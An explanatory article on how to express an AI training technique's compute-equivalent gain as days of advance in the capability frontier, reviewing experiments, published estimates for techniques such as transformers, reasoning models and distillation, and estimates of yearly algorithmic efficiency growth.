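# How many days does one research technique bring AI forward? Converting a capability gain into calendar time

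## What does it mean to say that a technique brought AI forward by some number of days?

AI researchers keep finding training methods that produce an equally capable model with fewer calculations, or a more capable model with the same number. People who follow the field sometimes describe the value of such a method in calendar time, for example by claiming that a certain paper sped up AI by two weeks. This means that the world's most capable models reach each new level of ability two weeks earlier than they would have if the technique had not come out when it did. The two weeks are always an estimate, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

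### Two curves

The frontier is the highest capability that any AI model has reached by a given date. On a graph with date along the bottom and capability up the side, one curve can show the frontier with the technique and another can show the frontier as it would have been without it. The curves coincide until a developer uses the technique in a leading model, after which the curve with the technique is higher. The frontier advance is the horizontal distance between the curves, which is how many days earlier the frontier reaches a given capability because of the technique. If the frontier reaches capability c on date T₁(c) with the technique and would have reached it on date T₀(c) without it, the frontier advance at c is T₀(c) − T₁(c).

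The same drawing appears in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay about human progress as a whole from the research non-profit Forethought. In the essay's version, one quality-of-life curve runs a year ahead of the other. The essay points out that a burst of faster progress may be brief but the lead it creates lasts, which also applies to AI.

Measuring the gap between the curves horizontally is useful because AI capability has no agreed unit. Two tests may give different results for how much better one model is than another. Switching tests can therefore stretch or squeeze the vertical axis, which changes the height of the gap but not its width, as long as both tests rank the models in the same order.

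The real frontier is less smooth than the drawing because it rises in steps as developers release new models. A developer with a more efficient method may also keep its release date and ship a slightly better model. The fourteen-day figure describes the trend across many releases, so we shouldn't expect any one launch to have moved by that much.

### Compute and its equivalents

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), used to train a model. Models improve in a fairly regular way as developers scale them up, which means increasing training compute and growing the model and its training data to match. A technique's benefit can therefore be expressed as an equivalent increase in compute. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the technique's result without using it. The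 framework goes back to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), which looks for cases where a smaller model with an enhancement outperforms a larger model without it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a model of a certain quality used to take 100 units of compute and a new technique reduces that to 80. The CEG is 100 ÷ 80 = 1.25. A developer who still spends all 100 units now gets a model that would have taken 125 units with the old method, assuming the gain is the same at that slightly larger scale. Those 125 units are the developer's effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms and data relative to a fixed reference method.

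Effective compute grows every year even without the technique, because developers buy more chips and find better methods. A technique that multiplies effective compute by 1.25 therefore brings the frontier to a level it would otherwise have reached somewhat later. Converting the gain into days means working out how much later.

### Research time, frontier time and threshold dates

At least three different quantities come in days, and a bare "two weeks" could refer to any of them.

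The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the network design that most language models have since used. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates its compute-equivalent gain at about 7.2, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7, and describes this as nearly two years of algorithmic progress in the field. This length of time is a research-time equivalent, meaning the time ordinary algorithmic progress would have taken to produce a gain of the same size.

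The frontier advance is smaller, because better algorithms are only one of the things that push the frontier up. In Ho and colleagues' stylised account of 2014 to 2023, algorithms improved by a factor of about 22,000 while the physical compute in training runs grew by a factor of around a million. These gains multiply, so we compare their logarithms. On that scale, the transformer's factor of 7 is about a fifth of nine years' algorithmic progress, which gives the "nearly two years". It is only about 8% of the combined growth in algorithms and compute, or roughly nine months' worth. Without the transformer, developers who kept adding compute and other improvements at the usual pace would have caught up in about that time.

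Neither number is very reliable by itself. Ho and colleagues warn that they never directly observed a gain as large as 22,000 and that their model cannot reliably estimate the effect of single innovations. But the gap between the two numbers does not depend on those details. Whenever training compute is growing, the research-time equivalent of a steady gain is larger than its frontier advance, and in this case it is more than twice as large.

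The third quantity, the change in the date at which AI crosses some distant threshold, is often the one people care about. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, graphs AI capability rising exponentially towards a line that marks the first "lethal" AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as people in all areas). Conjecture argued that a slight gain early on can make AI reach that line significantly sooner.

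If a technique raises effective compute by a fixed factor and growth then continues at its old rate, a lead of two weeks today is still a lead of two weeks at the threshold. On a graph, the vertical gap between the two exponential curves grows, but the horizontal gap, which is the lead in time, stays the same, because multiplying an exponential by a constant only shifts it sideways. For the lead to widen, the early gain must also speed up later progress, for instance by attracting investors or giving researchers better AI tools. That may happen, but it needs its own evidence.

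The lead can also shrink. If somebody else would have found the technique a few months later, the curve without it catches up. Or progress may run into a constraint that the technique doesn't relax. Forethought notes that if only some domains advance, the domains left behind may hold them back. If AI can't reach the threshold until a new data centre is finished, a better training algorithm won't get the data centre finished sooner.

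### A shift or a change of slope

The philosopher Toby Ord gives the general form of this distinction in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. He writes about the whole future of civilisation, but the same distinction applies here. An "advancement" makes everything after it happen earlier by a fixed time, such as ten days. A "speed-up" compresses the trajectory by a factor, so the lead keeps growing. With a 1% speed-up, people achieve in 100 years what would have taken them 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010.

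Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* describes a change of slope in which a laboratory whose compute requirements used to halve every 12 months acquires AI that makes them halve every 4 months. After one year at the new pace, the laboratory has made three years' worth of algorithmic progress and is two years ahead of its old path. After two years, it is four years ahead. By contrast, a single technique that halves the compute requirement once is worth 12 months of research time at the old pace, and is still worth 12 months five years later.

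A figure such as "two weeks" assumes a shift, because a change of slope doesn't correspond to a single number of days. Most techniques that somewhat reduce the compute needed for training probably do produce a shift, but some also change the slope. Ho and colleagues suggest that their estimate for the transformer may be too low if the design also gave developers a convenient way to use far more compute productively. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the CEG as a function of the amount of compute, because some techniques save a larger share of compute in larger models. The lead from such a technique can widen as training runs grow, even if nobody improves the technique further.

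Ord cautions that an apparent speed-up may be an advancement. If a development that quickens progress was bound to happen eventually, whoever causes it now has only made it happen earlier. He thinks this is probably true of agriculture, which arose independently in at least five parts of the world.

### Gains that only help others catch up

A technique can save a great deal of compute without bringing the frontier forward. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is an example. A post in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, for about 3% of the compute. Taken at face value, that is a compute-equivalent gain of more than 30. But DistilBERT could exist only because BERT already did. If the largest training run to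 date used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation lets other developers approach the resulting model with far less compute, but it doesn't let anyone train a better model with 10²⁵ FLOP. The frontier curve therefore doesn't move, and the horizontal distance is zero.

Even this example isn't clear-cut. According to the post, there is some chance that OpenAI distilled its o3 model in part from a larger one, GPT-4.5, so distillation may sometimes help produce leading models as well.

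Most improvements in efficiency help leaders and followers alike. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect, where more developers can afford a given level of performance, from a performance effect, where a given budget buys higher performance. Developers with the largest budgets tend to reach new capabilities first, so only the performance effect on those developers counts towards the frontier advance. That effect can be missing, for example, because the leaders already use the technique in secret and publication informs only their rivals, or because there is little performance left to gain. Pilz and colleagues point out that programs that recognise handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s.

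The distinction also matters for reading statistics on the pace of progress. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years. This is catch-up progress, which makes it possible to reach an existing capability with less compute. By 2019 nobody at the frontier was trying to match AlexNet, so applying the factor of 44 to the frontier requires justifying the assumption that the same improvements also worked in the largest models of the day.

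### Why anyone makes the estimate

Much of the interest in this question comes from people who work on AI safety. A method for making models follow instructions more reliably, or for understanding their inner workings, may also make them cheaper to train or more useful. If faster progress leaves less time to prepare for dangerous systems, that side effect is a harm done by the research. Conjecture holds that anyone who sees more than a 10% chance of catastrophe from unaligned AGI should regard speeding up public progress towards it as obviously bad, and that small accelerations add up if every safety researcher excuses their own. Others argue that safety researchers are few, that their incidental contribution to capabilities is a small part of the total, and that other people would soon have done the same work. These arguments appear in the dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback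 (RLHF), which trains models on people's judgements of their answers.

The two sides can check an estimate in days more easily than a claim that the effect is "small" or "large". An estimate in days also helps people weigh a safety paper's harm against its benefit, because a paper that brings the frontier forward by an afternoon calls for a different decision from one that brings it forward by three months.

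The calculation runs as follows:

1. Measure the technique's compute-equivalent gain.
2. Estimate how fast effective compute at the frontier grows in a year.
3. Work out how many days of that growth the gain is worth.
4. Correct for any difference between the models in the experiment and the largest models in use.
5. Allow for how many leading developers adopt the technique, and for how soon somebody else would have found it.
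6. Carry the uncertainty of every step through to a range of days.

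## How is a technique's gain expressed as a saving in compute?

Researchers measure a compute-equivalent gain by training models with and without a technique and comparing how much compute each version needs to reach the same result. That result is usually the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Loss is convenient because it falls fairly smoothly as training compute rises, while scores on exams or coding tests can stay flat and then jump.

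### Reading the gain off a curve

Tom Davidson and three co-authors laid out the steps in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They had in mind techniques that developers apply after a model's main training, but the same steps work for techniques used during training:

1. Train the baseline, which is the model without the technique, at several levels of compute. At each level, choose the model size and amount of data that give the lowest loss.
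2. Fit a curve of loss against compute to those runs.
3. Train a model with the technique, using compute C, and measure its loss on the same test text.
4. Find the point on the baseline curve that has this loss and read off its compute, C′. The CEG is C′ ÷ C.

A badly tuned baseline has a higher loss than the old method would reach with good tuning, so comparing the technique against it overstates the gain.

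The compute in step 3 has to include any compute the technique itself adds. Suppose a technique lets a model reach the target loss in 20% fewer training steps, but each step uses 10% more compute. Training then takes 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88 times the old compute, so the CEG is 1 ÷ 0.88, or about 1.14. Counting only the steps would give 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25.

The gain also has a formal definition that starts from the saving. Write L_old(C) for the loss that the old method reaches with compute C, and L_new(C) for the loss that the new method reaches. The gain f(C) is the number that satisfies

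L_new(C ÷ f(C)) = L_old(C).

The new method with compute C ÷ f(C) matches the old method with compute C. The four-step procedure instead starts with the new method's result and finds the compute the old method would need to match it. Davidson and colleagues point out that the two approaches agree only if the gain is the same at every scale. An estimate should therefore state the amount of compute at which it holds.

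### How a small fall in loss becomes a large gain

Loss curves for language models usually resemble a power law. Take an invented one,

L(C) = 1.7 + 1.3 × C^(−0.15),

with C in multiples of some reference budget. The 1.7 is loss that no amount of compute removes, because text is partly unpredictable. With one unit of compute the baseline reaches a loss of 3.00. With two units it reaches 2.87, so doubling the compute lowers the loss by only about 4%.

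Now suppose that a new technique brings the loss down to 2.96 with one unit of compute. To find the CEG, we ask how much compute the baseline needs for 2.96:

1.7 + 1.3 × C′^(−0.15) = 2.96, so C′ = (1.30 ÷ 1.26)^(1/0.15) ≈ 1.23.

A fall in loss of just over 1% is equivalent to 23% more compute. The exponent of 1/0.15 magnifies both the small ratio and any measurement error. If the technique's true loss could be anywhere from 2.95 to 2.97, its CEG could be anywhere from 1.30 to 1.17. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting values can easily end with slightly different losses, so a claimed gain of a few percent needs repeated runs to support it.

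For a gain this small, the researcher only needs to know how steep the baseline curve is near the test. A gain of 10 or 100 is harder to estimate, because the matching baseline model may be far larger than any the researcher has trained. The estimate then depends on how the fitted curve continues beyond the data.

### A small experiment at the University of Chicago

In *LLM-e Guess*, Foley, Guo and colleagues (2025) carried out a simplified version of this measurement at the Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab). As a baseline, they trained a scaled-down copy of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, for 50,000 steps on web text. They then changed one component at a time and recorded how soon each altered model reached the baseline's 25,000-step and 50,000-step losses.

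Three of the techniques they tried are now common. Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) rescales the numbers inside the network using their mean and variance. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) encodes each token's position by rotating the list of numbers that represents the token. FlashAttention speeds up attention, the operation that relates each token to the others, by computing it in chunks, which moves less data in and out of the chip's slower memory.

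The first four columns below give the results of Foley and colleagues. The last column follows from their figures by arithmetic.

| Change to the baseline | Loss after 50,000 steps | Training time (minutes) | Published CEG | Saving in training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.49 | 330 | 1 | 1 |
| LayerNorm | 3.39 | 341 | 2.24–2.35 | 2.2–2.3 |
| RoPE | 3.44 | 355 | 1.42–1.54 | 1.3–1.4 |
| FlashAttention | 3.49 | 250 | 0.71–0.81 | 0.9–1.1 |
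| All three | 3.34 | 290 | 3.03–3.14 | 3.5–3.6 |

FlashAttention left the loss unchanged and cut training time by nearly a quarter, yet its published CEG is below 1, as if it wasted compute. This is because Foley and colleagues calculated compute by multiplying the number of steps by the chip's utilisation, the share of its peak speed that it achieves. FlashAttention raised utilisation from 11.3% to 15.0%, so each step counted as more compute. But a training step involves about the same arithmetic however fast the chip runs. Utilisation multiplied by training time is almost equal for all the runs, which confirms that 50,000 steps used about the same compute in each.

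If only steps are counted, FlashAttention's gain is about 1 and the combined gain of the three techniques is about 3.5. The study's summary also gives 3.5 for the best combination, as does *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a newsletter article by one of the researchers.

The experiment used very small models. Josephson gives their size as about 165 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), but the settings listed in the study, with eight layers and a width of 512, imply about 50 million. Either way, the result by itself is weak evidence about models thousands of times larger. The team also estimated the savings from single training runs instead of fitting a curve to separately optimised models. They measured loss, so we don't know how much better the altered models would be at any practical task.

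A gain of 3.5 also depends on how outdated the baseline is. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists Meta's Llama 3 as using RoPE, FlashAttention and RMSNorm, a relative of LayerNorm. A developer whose model already has these techniques gains nothing by adopting them. To measure how far a technique advances the frontier, the right baseline is the best method that leading developers had just before the technique came out.

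The experiment also gives a little evidence about how gains combine. If techniques act independently, their gains multiply. The product of the three published gains is between 2.37 and 2.79, a bit less than the 3.03 to 3.14 the team measured for the combination, so these techniques may have helped one another slightly. That may not be typical, since Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish when developers apply several enhancements to the same task, though they had too little data to test this.

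### Estimates from published models

Researchers often lack the resources for even a small experiment, so they compare models that other people have already trained. Using this method, Foley and colleagues put the transformer's CEG at 10 to 50, above the 7.2 that Ho and colleagues estimated. The upper figure comes from a translation test in which a transformer trained with 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP did about as well as an older system that took 1.2 × 10²¹. The comparison overstates the transformer's gain because the older system was an ensemble, which pools the answers of several trained models and takes a lot of compute to get a good score.

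Estimates of the gain from mixture-of-experts, a design in which a model contains many sub-networks and uses only a few for each token, vary widely. Foley and colleagues estimate its CEG at 7 to 11. The 11 comes from comparing DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, with a Llama 3.1 model of similar quality that took 30.8 million. They acknowledge that the two models ran on different chips and that DeepSeek used other improvements too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, puts the gain at about 2, or perhaps 3 with DeepSeek's refinements. The lower range is more plausible for the design alone, because the 11 includes the effects of everything else that differed between the two models.

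Developers know more about their own methods than they publish, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described typical gains in a 2025 essay that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes. According to Amodei, every leading AI company regularly finds "compute multipliers", often small ones of about 1.2, sometimes medium ones of about 2, and occasionally very large ones of about 10. So 1.2 is a reasonable first guess for an improvement that a leading company thinks worth adopting. Four independent improvements of that size multiply to about 2.

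Amodei's multipliers aren't quite the same as the CEG, however. He defines them by cost, so a multiplier of 2 means that a result that used to cost $10 million now costs $5 million, and he includes ways of running a model more efficiently on its hardware. FlashAttention would count as a gain under this definition even though it saves almost no FLOP.

The broader definition makes it easy to count the same improvement twice. In an example from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a company's chips run at 60% utilisation. The company buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and utilisation drops to 40%. Its engineers then restore it to 60%, which makes the enlarged cluster 1.5 times more productive. Recording this as an algorithmic gain of 1.5 counts it twice if the new chips have already been counted at 60% utilisation. The essay voices a suspicion that some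 of Amodei's figures involve this kind of double counting, but acknowledges that it was written by someone with no experience of training language models.

### From a test score to compute

Developers apply many important techniques after pretraining, the long and expensive phase in which a model learns to predict text. They may train the model further on selected examples, teach it to use a search engine, or have it write out its reasoning. These techniques can greatly improve a model's answers without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so researchers measure their gains with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

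Converting a benchmark gain into compute requires knowing how the score rises with pretraining compute. Davidson and colleagues consider a model that proposes many solutions to a mathematics problem and a second model, called a verifier, that picks one. Training the verifier on human judgements of every step, instead of only on whether the final answer was right, raised the share of problems solved by about 8 percentage points. Without this change, using roughly 200 times more pretraining compute raised the share by 20 points, from 52% to 72%. If multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same number of points, an 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

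The estimated saving depends heavily on how steeply the score rises with compute. Suppose, for illustration, a technique adds 10 points on each of two benchmarks. On the first, ten times the compute adds 20 points, so the technique is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(10/20), or about 3. On the second, ten times the compute adds only 5 points, so the same gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by 100. A very large CEG may therefore mean only that more pretraining barely raises the score on that test.

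Davidson and colleagues surveyed the enhancements that researchers had published by 2023. Most of the gains they could estimate were equivalent to more than 5 times the training compute, and many to more than 20 times. The extra training typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools beat GPT-3 on questions of fact and arithmetic, although GPT-3's training had used about 20 times more compute. The tools did not significantly improve the smaller model's translation.

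These numbers are gains on particular benchmarks, not twentyfold improvements in AI generally. For each benchmark, the survey normally kept the highest gain any pair of models showed. The researchers behind each technique had also chosen the benchmarks, and they may have chosen ones on which it did well. Davidson and colleagues warned that some of their fitted estimates were implausibly high. They got a gain of 1.2 million on one mathematics benchmark by fitting curves to the results of a model that had specialised mathematical training and took a majority vote among its answers.

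The two estimates for chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before it answers, show how fragile the method is. The first used Google's PaLM models and gave gains of about 9 or more on several benchmarks. But the largest PaLM model was trained on too little data for its size, so it was weaker than its compute should have made it, which made the technique look better. The second used models that probably didn't have this fault and gave gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven benchmarks. On an eighth, the larger baseline model happened to score worse than the smaller one, so the fitted curve sloped the wrong way and the formula gave a meaningless 0.05, which would imply that reasoning step by step was very harmful.

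### Reasoning models

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg applied the approach to reasoning models, which developers train to work through long chains of thought before answering. For each benchmark, they fitted a curve relating the scores of OpenAI's earlier GPT models to their pretraining compute. They used an S-shaped curve because scores can't go below zero or above 100%. They then paired o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, with GPT-4o, the ordinary model it was probably built from. They used the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute would normally go with o1's score, and divided this by GPT-4o's actual compute to get the CEG.

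On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the gain was about 9. Across the benchmarks and models tested, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of around 10. On these tests, the shift to reasoning models may have produced a larger gain than the transformer did.

The gain varied a good deal from test to test. For one version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was four times as large on a set of competition mathematics problems as on GPQA Diamond. Ho and Berg found essentially no gain on about 10% of the benchmarks they looked at. They think the variation is partly due to how easily a computer can check the answers. A mathematics problem has a definite solution, which gives a clear training signal, and AI companies have put a lot of effort into mathematics. Reasoning brought little improvement on a creative writing benchmark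 or on one that involves identifying where a photograph was taken. Ho and Berg aren't sure of this explanation, because reasoning models did well on some other open-ended and visual tests.

Any single number for reasoning models therefore depends on which abilities one has in mind. A figure of 10 or more could be justified for predicting when AI will automate mathematics, but the figure for the quality of its fiction should be close to 1. Even for a fixed benchmark, the estimate rests on guesses. OpenAI hasn't said that o1 is based on GPT-4o, and a base model that already scores above the curve for its compute will make the gain from reasoning look too large. Ho and Berg also note that they ignored pretraining improvements among the models used to fit the curve, which makes the gain look too small.

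Part of a reasoning model's improvement comes from writing far more text before it answers, rather than from training. This takes compute every time somebody uses the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and its extended thinking mode increased that by a further factor of 10 to 20. Ho and Berg compared the model with this mode on and off, and attributed roughly half of the gain to the training and half to the longer thinking.

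### Gains that don't fit the measure

If a technique raises running costs, the increase should be reported alongside its CEG. In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, having a verifier choose among 100 candidate solutions had a CEG of more than 26 on a mathematics benchmark, but each answer cost about 200 times as much to produce. Whether this brings the frontier forward depends on the use. A company can afford it for a few valuable problems, such as designing a new chip, long before it can afford it for every customer's question. Multi-query attention, which lets parts of the attention mechanism share stored data, instead lowers running costs. Foley and colleagues report that it made one kind of text generation about 12 times faster but left training time almost unchanged, so they give it a CEG of 1 for training.

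Some techniques save time without saving arithmetic. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* classes FlashAttention as a more efficient way of doing mathematically equivalent operations. In their literature survey, Foley and colleagues nevertheless gave it a CEG of 2 to 4, which is how many times faster it makes the attention calculation. Attention is only part of the work, and in their own experiment the whole training run became about 1.3 times faster. That speedup can still bring the frontier forward, because a company that has booked a cluster for three months can fit more training into that time. But the benefit then appears as growth in training compute, so also including it in the CEG would count it twice.

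Longer context is harder to express in FLOP. A model's context is the amount of text it can take into account at once, and early transformers needed so much memory for long texts that the chips would have sat nearly idle. Later techniques removed much of this obstacle, which made it possible to give a model a whole book or a large computer program. A loss measured on short passages doesn't capture this benefit. The XLab experiment used passages of 512 tokens, so it didn't measure RoPE's benefit on longer ones. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* calls these techniques probably very important but finds no way to quantify them.

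Some techniques give a model an ability it would otherwise lack. Davidson and colleagues mention an AI system that can search the web, write code and operate laboratory equipment to synthesise chemicals. A language model alone can't operate the equipment, however much compute is used to train it, so the CEG has no meaningful value. They suggest comparing one such system with another, which would measure an improvement in the design but not the value of having the ability at all.

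Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) mostly changes how a model behaves. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, first on human demonstrations and then with RLHF, people preferred the new model's answers by a wide margin. Davidson and colleagues calculate that the two steps together were equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of more than 3,900. They call the figure overly optimistic because RLHF trains a model to satisfy people's preferences. On many standard language benchmarks the same training brought no gain, and on three others the gain was above 130. Most of the 3,900 reflects how poor the original GPT-3 was at doing what people asked, which a larger GPT-3 would hardly have put right. Converting that factor into days would therefore give the misleading result that RLHF brought the frontier forward by years.

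Measuring a gain in compute also leaves out human work. The mathematics verifier used 800,000 step-by-step human judgements. At five seconds each, these would take more than 1,000 hours of labour, while the extra training used about 0.001% of the compute used for pretraining. If labels like these limit progress, a large compute-equivalent gain overstates how easily other developers could get the same result.

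### Distillation and the teacher's compute

Distillation produces large apparent gains because the usual calculation includes the compute used to train the student model but not the compute used to train the teacher. Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model, was trained on detailed answers that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote to a large and varied set of questions. It roughly matched ChatGPT across a broad range of tests. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training ChatGPT took about 10 times as much compute as training Orca, so they give the technique a CEG of about 10.

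Orca's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) depends heavily on whether we count the compute used to train its teacher models. Orca's own training took about 8 × 10²² FLOP. OpenAI hasn't published the figure for GPT-4, one of the teachers, but a common estimate is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or around 240 times as much. If we added all of this to Orca's training compute, the total would be about 25 times ChatGPT's and the CEG would be about 0.04.

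Whether 10 or 0.04 is the right figure depends on the purpose. A company that has already trained a large model for its own customers needs extra compute only to generate the answers and train the student, so distillation gives it a small model for little extra compute. For a company that wants to build the most capable model in the world, the teacher's compute is what matters, as it was with DistilBERT.

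Developers also use outputs from one generation of models to train another, which makes it hard to isolate one technique's gain. According to Ho and Berg, DeepSeek built an early version of its reasoning model R1 on the older V2.5, trained V3 partly on that version's outputs, and then built the released R1 on V3. Comparing R1 with V3 would therefore understate the value of reasoning training, because V3 had already gained some of the benefit from the early R1's outputs.

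## How fast is AI training becoming more efficient?

We convert a compute-equivalent gain into time by comparing it with the progress that happens anyway. That progress comes from growth in training compute and from algorithmic efficiency growth, which is the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year through better algorithms and data. If the factor is 3, a model that takes 100 units of compute to train today will take about 33 next year and 11 the year after, so the requirement halves every seven and a half months.

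Researchers disagree widely about how much more efficient AI training becomes each year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year. Some of the spread comes from limited data, but some of the estimates also measure different things, so taking the middle of the range wouldn't help.

### Following the cheapest model

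The more direct method fixes a capability level and tracks the least compute anyone has used to reach it. A researcher lists the models at or above that level in order of release, keeps each one that needed less compute than all its predecessors, and fits a line through them. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* did this for image classifiers and found that the compute needed fell 44-fold in seven years. That is equivalent to halving every 16 months, or falling by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

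In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher applied the method to language models released between 2023 and 2025. The work is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Scher took estimates of training compute from Epoch AI and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores, he fitted a line showing how the compute needed to reach that score fell over time. The median decline was a factor of 16 a year. An average weighted toward the scores he trusted more gave a factor of 57, which he rounded to 60.

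The rates from individual lines are erratic. At a score of 45, six models set records within seven months, and the line through them falls by a factor of 30,000 a year. At a score of 50, only two models set records, five weeks apart, and the line falls by a factor of 2.1 a year.

Short intervals cause much of this trouble. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If we treat that as one month's progress and extend it over a year, we get an efficiency gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million times. That figure is implausible because the difference in compute reflects the two companies' different methods and budgets, rather than a month of progress.

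The method is also more sensitive to underestimates of compute than to overestimates. Companies often don't publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. If an estimate is far too low, that model becomes the record-holder and pulls the line down, while an estimate that is far too high usually has no effect. Scher reports that an early version of his analysis gave a factor of around 200 because of a couple of mistaken compute estimates.

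As a check, he compared two models from the same developer, Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with about a tenth of the training compute, which implies that training efficiency grew by a factor of roughly 40 a year. But the newer model is a reasoning model that writes many more tokens per answer, so part of the improvement comes from the extra compute it uses each time it runs.

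### Fitting a model of compute and date

The alternative is to use all the models at once and estimate statistically how much of their improvement came from compute and how much from the passage of time. Ho and colleagues did this in 2024 with 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They assumed that a model's loss L follows

L = E + A ÷ (N × q_N)^α + B ÷ (D × q_D)^β.

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and E is the loss that no amount of either can remove. The terms q_N and q_D describe how efficiently the developer uses parameters and data, and the model assumes that both grow exponentially with the date. Fitting the equation gives estimates of how much the loss falls as models and datasets grow, and how much it falls each year at a fixed size. Together these estimates give the yearly reduction in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Ho and colleagues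 found that this requirement halved every 8.4 months, a factor of 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by a team that Anson Ho again led, uses benchmark scores instead of loss. The team first placed models on a common capability scale. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b,

where b stands for the quality of a model's algorithms and data. They estimated k from families of models that one developer had trained in several sizes with similar methods, and used it to calculate b for every other model. The yearly rise in b, divided by k, gives the algorithmic efficiency growth on a logarithmic scale.

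The size of the result can be checked from the study's own figures, which attribute 0.30 units of capability growth a year to better algorithms and data, and 0.27 to more compute. If training compute was growing fivefold a year, better algorithms and data added as much capability each year as multiplying compute by 5^(0.30 ÷ 0.27), or about 6. The result depends heavily on k, which the team estimated from only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama families.

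In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker measured capability in a third way, by the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete. They modelled this length as depending on compute and algorithms, and assumed that developers find better algorithms by spending compute on experiments. Under this model, the growth in task length implies algorithmic efficiency growth of about 3.5 a year.

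The table gives these estimates and a best guess that Anson Ho published in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026 after reviewing the literature.

| Estimate | Method | Data | Yearly factor | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Statistical model | Loss of 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 (95%, with updated data) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main estimate | Statistical model, with k from model families | Combined benchmark scores | 6 | 2–50 (95%) |
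| Same study, alternative | Ordinary regression | Combined benchmark scores | 20 | 7–40 (95%) |
| Same study, direct check | Cheapest model at a fixed capability | Combined benchmark scores | 10 (median) | 2–400 (full range) |
| Scher for MIRI, December 2025 | Cheapest model at a fixed capability | Average of ten benchmarks, 2023–2025 | 16 (median) to 57 (weighted average) | 2–200 (80%), around an overall guess of 20 |
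| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Statistical model | Length of software tasks, 2019–2025 | 3.5 | 2–40 (95%) |
| Anson Ho, February 2026 | Judgement | Published estimates | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |

The first interval was much narrower in the original paper, about 1.8 to 6.3. It widened when the researchers updated their data, although the central estimate hardly changed. Ho's own guess is higher than his 2024 estimate partly because he tried to count all the compute and all the improvements in training, including those after pretraining. Developers publish so little about their post-training compute that nobody has measured a reliable trend for it. Ho adds that his guess might change from day to day.

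Ho still thinks it is believable that efficiency grows severalfold a year, because different methods and individual comparisons both support that rate. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about the same training compute as GPT-3 from 2020 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho calculates that this is equivalent to efficiency growing by a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

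### Do the biggest spenders have the best algorithms?

Ho and colleagues (2024) fitted an equation that treats all developers in a given year as equally efficient. This assumption is clearly false, and Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) showed how it can distort the result.

If the developers with the most training data also have the best algorithms, their models are better for both reasons, but the equation accounts only for the data. It would then attribute too much of the improvement to data, making the estimated rate of algorithmic progress too low.

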